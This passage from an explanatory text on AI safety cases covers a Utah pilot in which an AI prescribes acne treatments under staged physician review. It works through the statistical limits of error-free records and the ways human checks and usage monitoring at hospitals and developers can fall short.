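A developer can also release a system in stages and reduce human checks as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to let an AI system prescribe medicines (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The one-year pilot covers only acne treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

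*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The safety argument changes at each stage. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Later, safety depends mostly on the AI being right, and the main evidence for this is how it performed while physicians were checking everything. If they found no errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit would be 0.6%. That may well be good enough for acne creams, but not for drugs where one mistake can kill.

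These figures are also accurate only if the physicians would have noticed the AI's errors. If a physician approved every prescription without reading it, the AI would have a perfect record even if it made mistakes. The company could test whether physicians notice errors by including some prescriptions with deliberate mistakes and cancelling them before they reach a patient.

Even a careful physician would miss some problems. If the AI relies on what patients report about themselves, a patient might leave out a pregnancy for fear that disclosing it would block the prescription. The physician would see the same incomplete answers as the AI, so the company would have to contact some patients later to find out how often this happens.

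The weekly sample is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If it contained 20 prescriptions and a fault affected one in a hundred, the physician would see an example in only about 18% of weeks.

### Where monitoring falls short

A log of how long each draft stays open also records how fast each doctor works, and a log of what staff type into an assistant may contain patients' details. A hospital can limit the intrusion by reporting figures for wards instead of individuals, but it may then miss, for example, that two exhausted doctors account for most of the fast approvals.

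Staff who feel watched may switch to tools the hospital cannot see, as many leaders in the Australian study of shadow AI expected after a ban. If the most hurried doctors stopped using the approved assistant, the indicator would improve because the share of fast approvals would fall, but the risk to patients would rise. The hospital should therefore also compare the number of drafts with the number of discharges. If it still sends 80 patients home each day but the assistant produces only 60 drafts, someone should ask how doctors are writing the other 20.

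Developers see less of how their systems are used than their customers do. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record a request and the answer, but it can't tell whether a doctor compared the answer with the patient's notes. Privacy rules can further limit what the company can see. Because Paige's system received slides without patients' identities, the company could not find out on its own which patients later proved to have cancer. A contract can require customers to report such results, but a hospital can report only the failures it notices.

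A developer that lets anyone download its model can observe very little of the model's use, because the developer receives no logs from other people's computers. It has no good way to carry out the last three of the five steps, since it has no reliable figure to compare with a threshold and nothing it can switch off. Its safety case should therefore avoid relying on claims about how people will use the model.

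A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can log the drafts, time the approvals and switch the model off. This lets it test an assumption about its own doctors that the model's developer cannot test.
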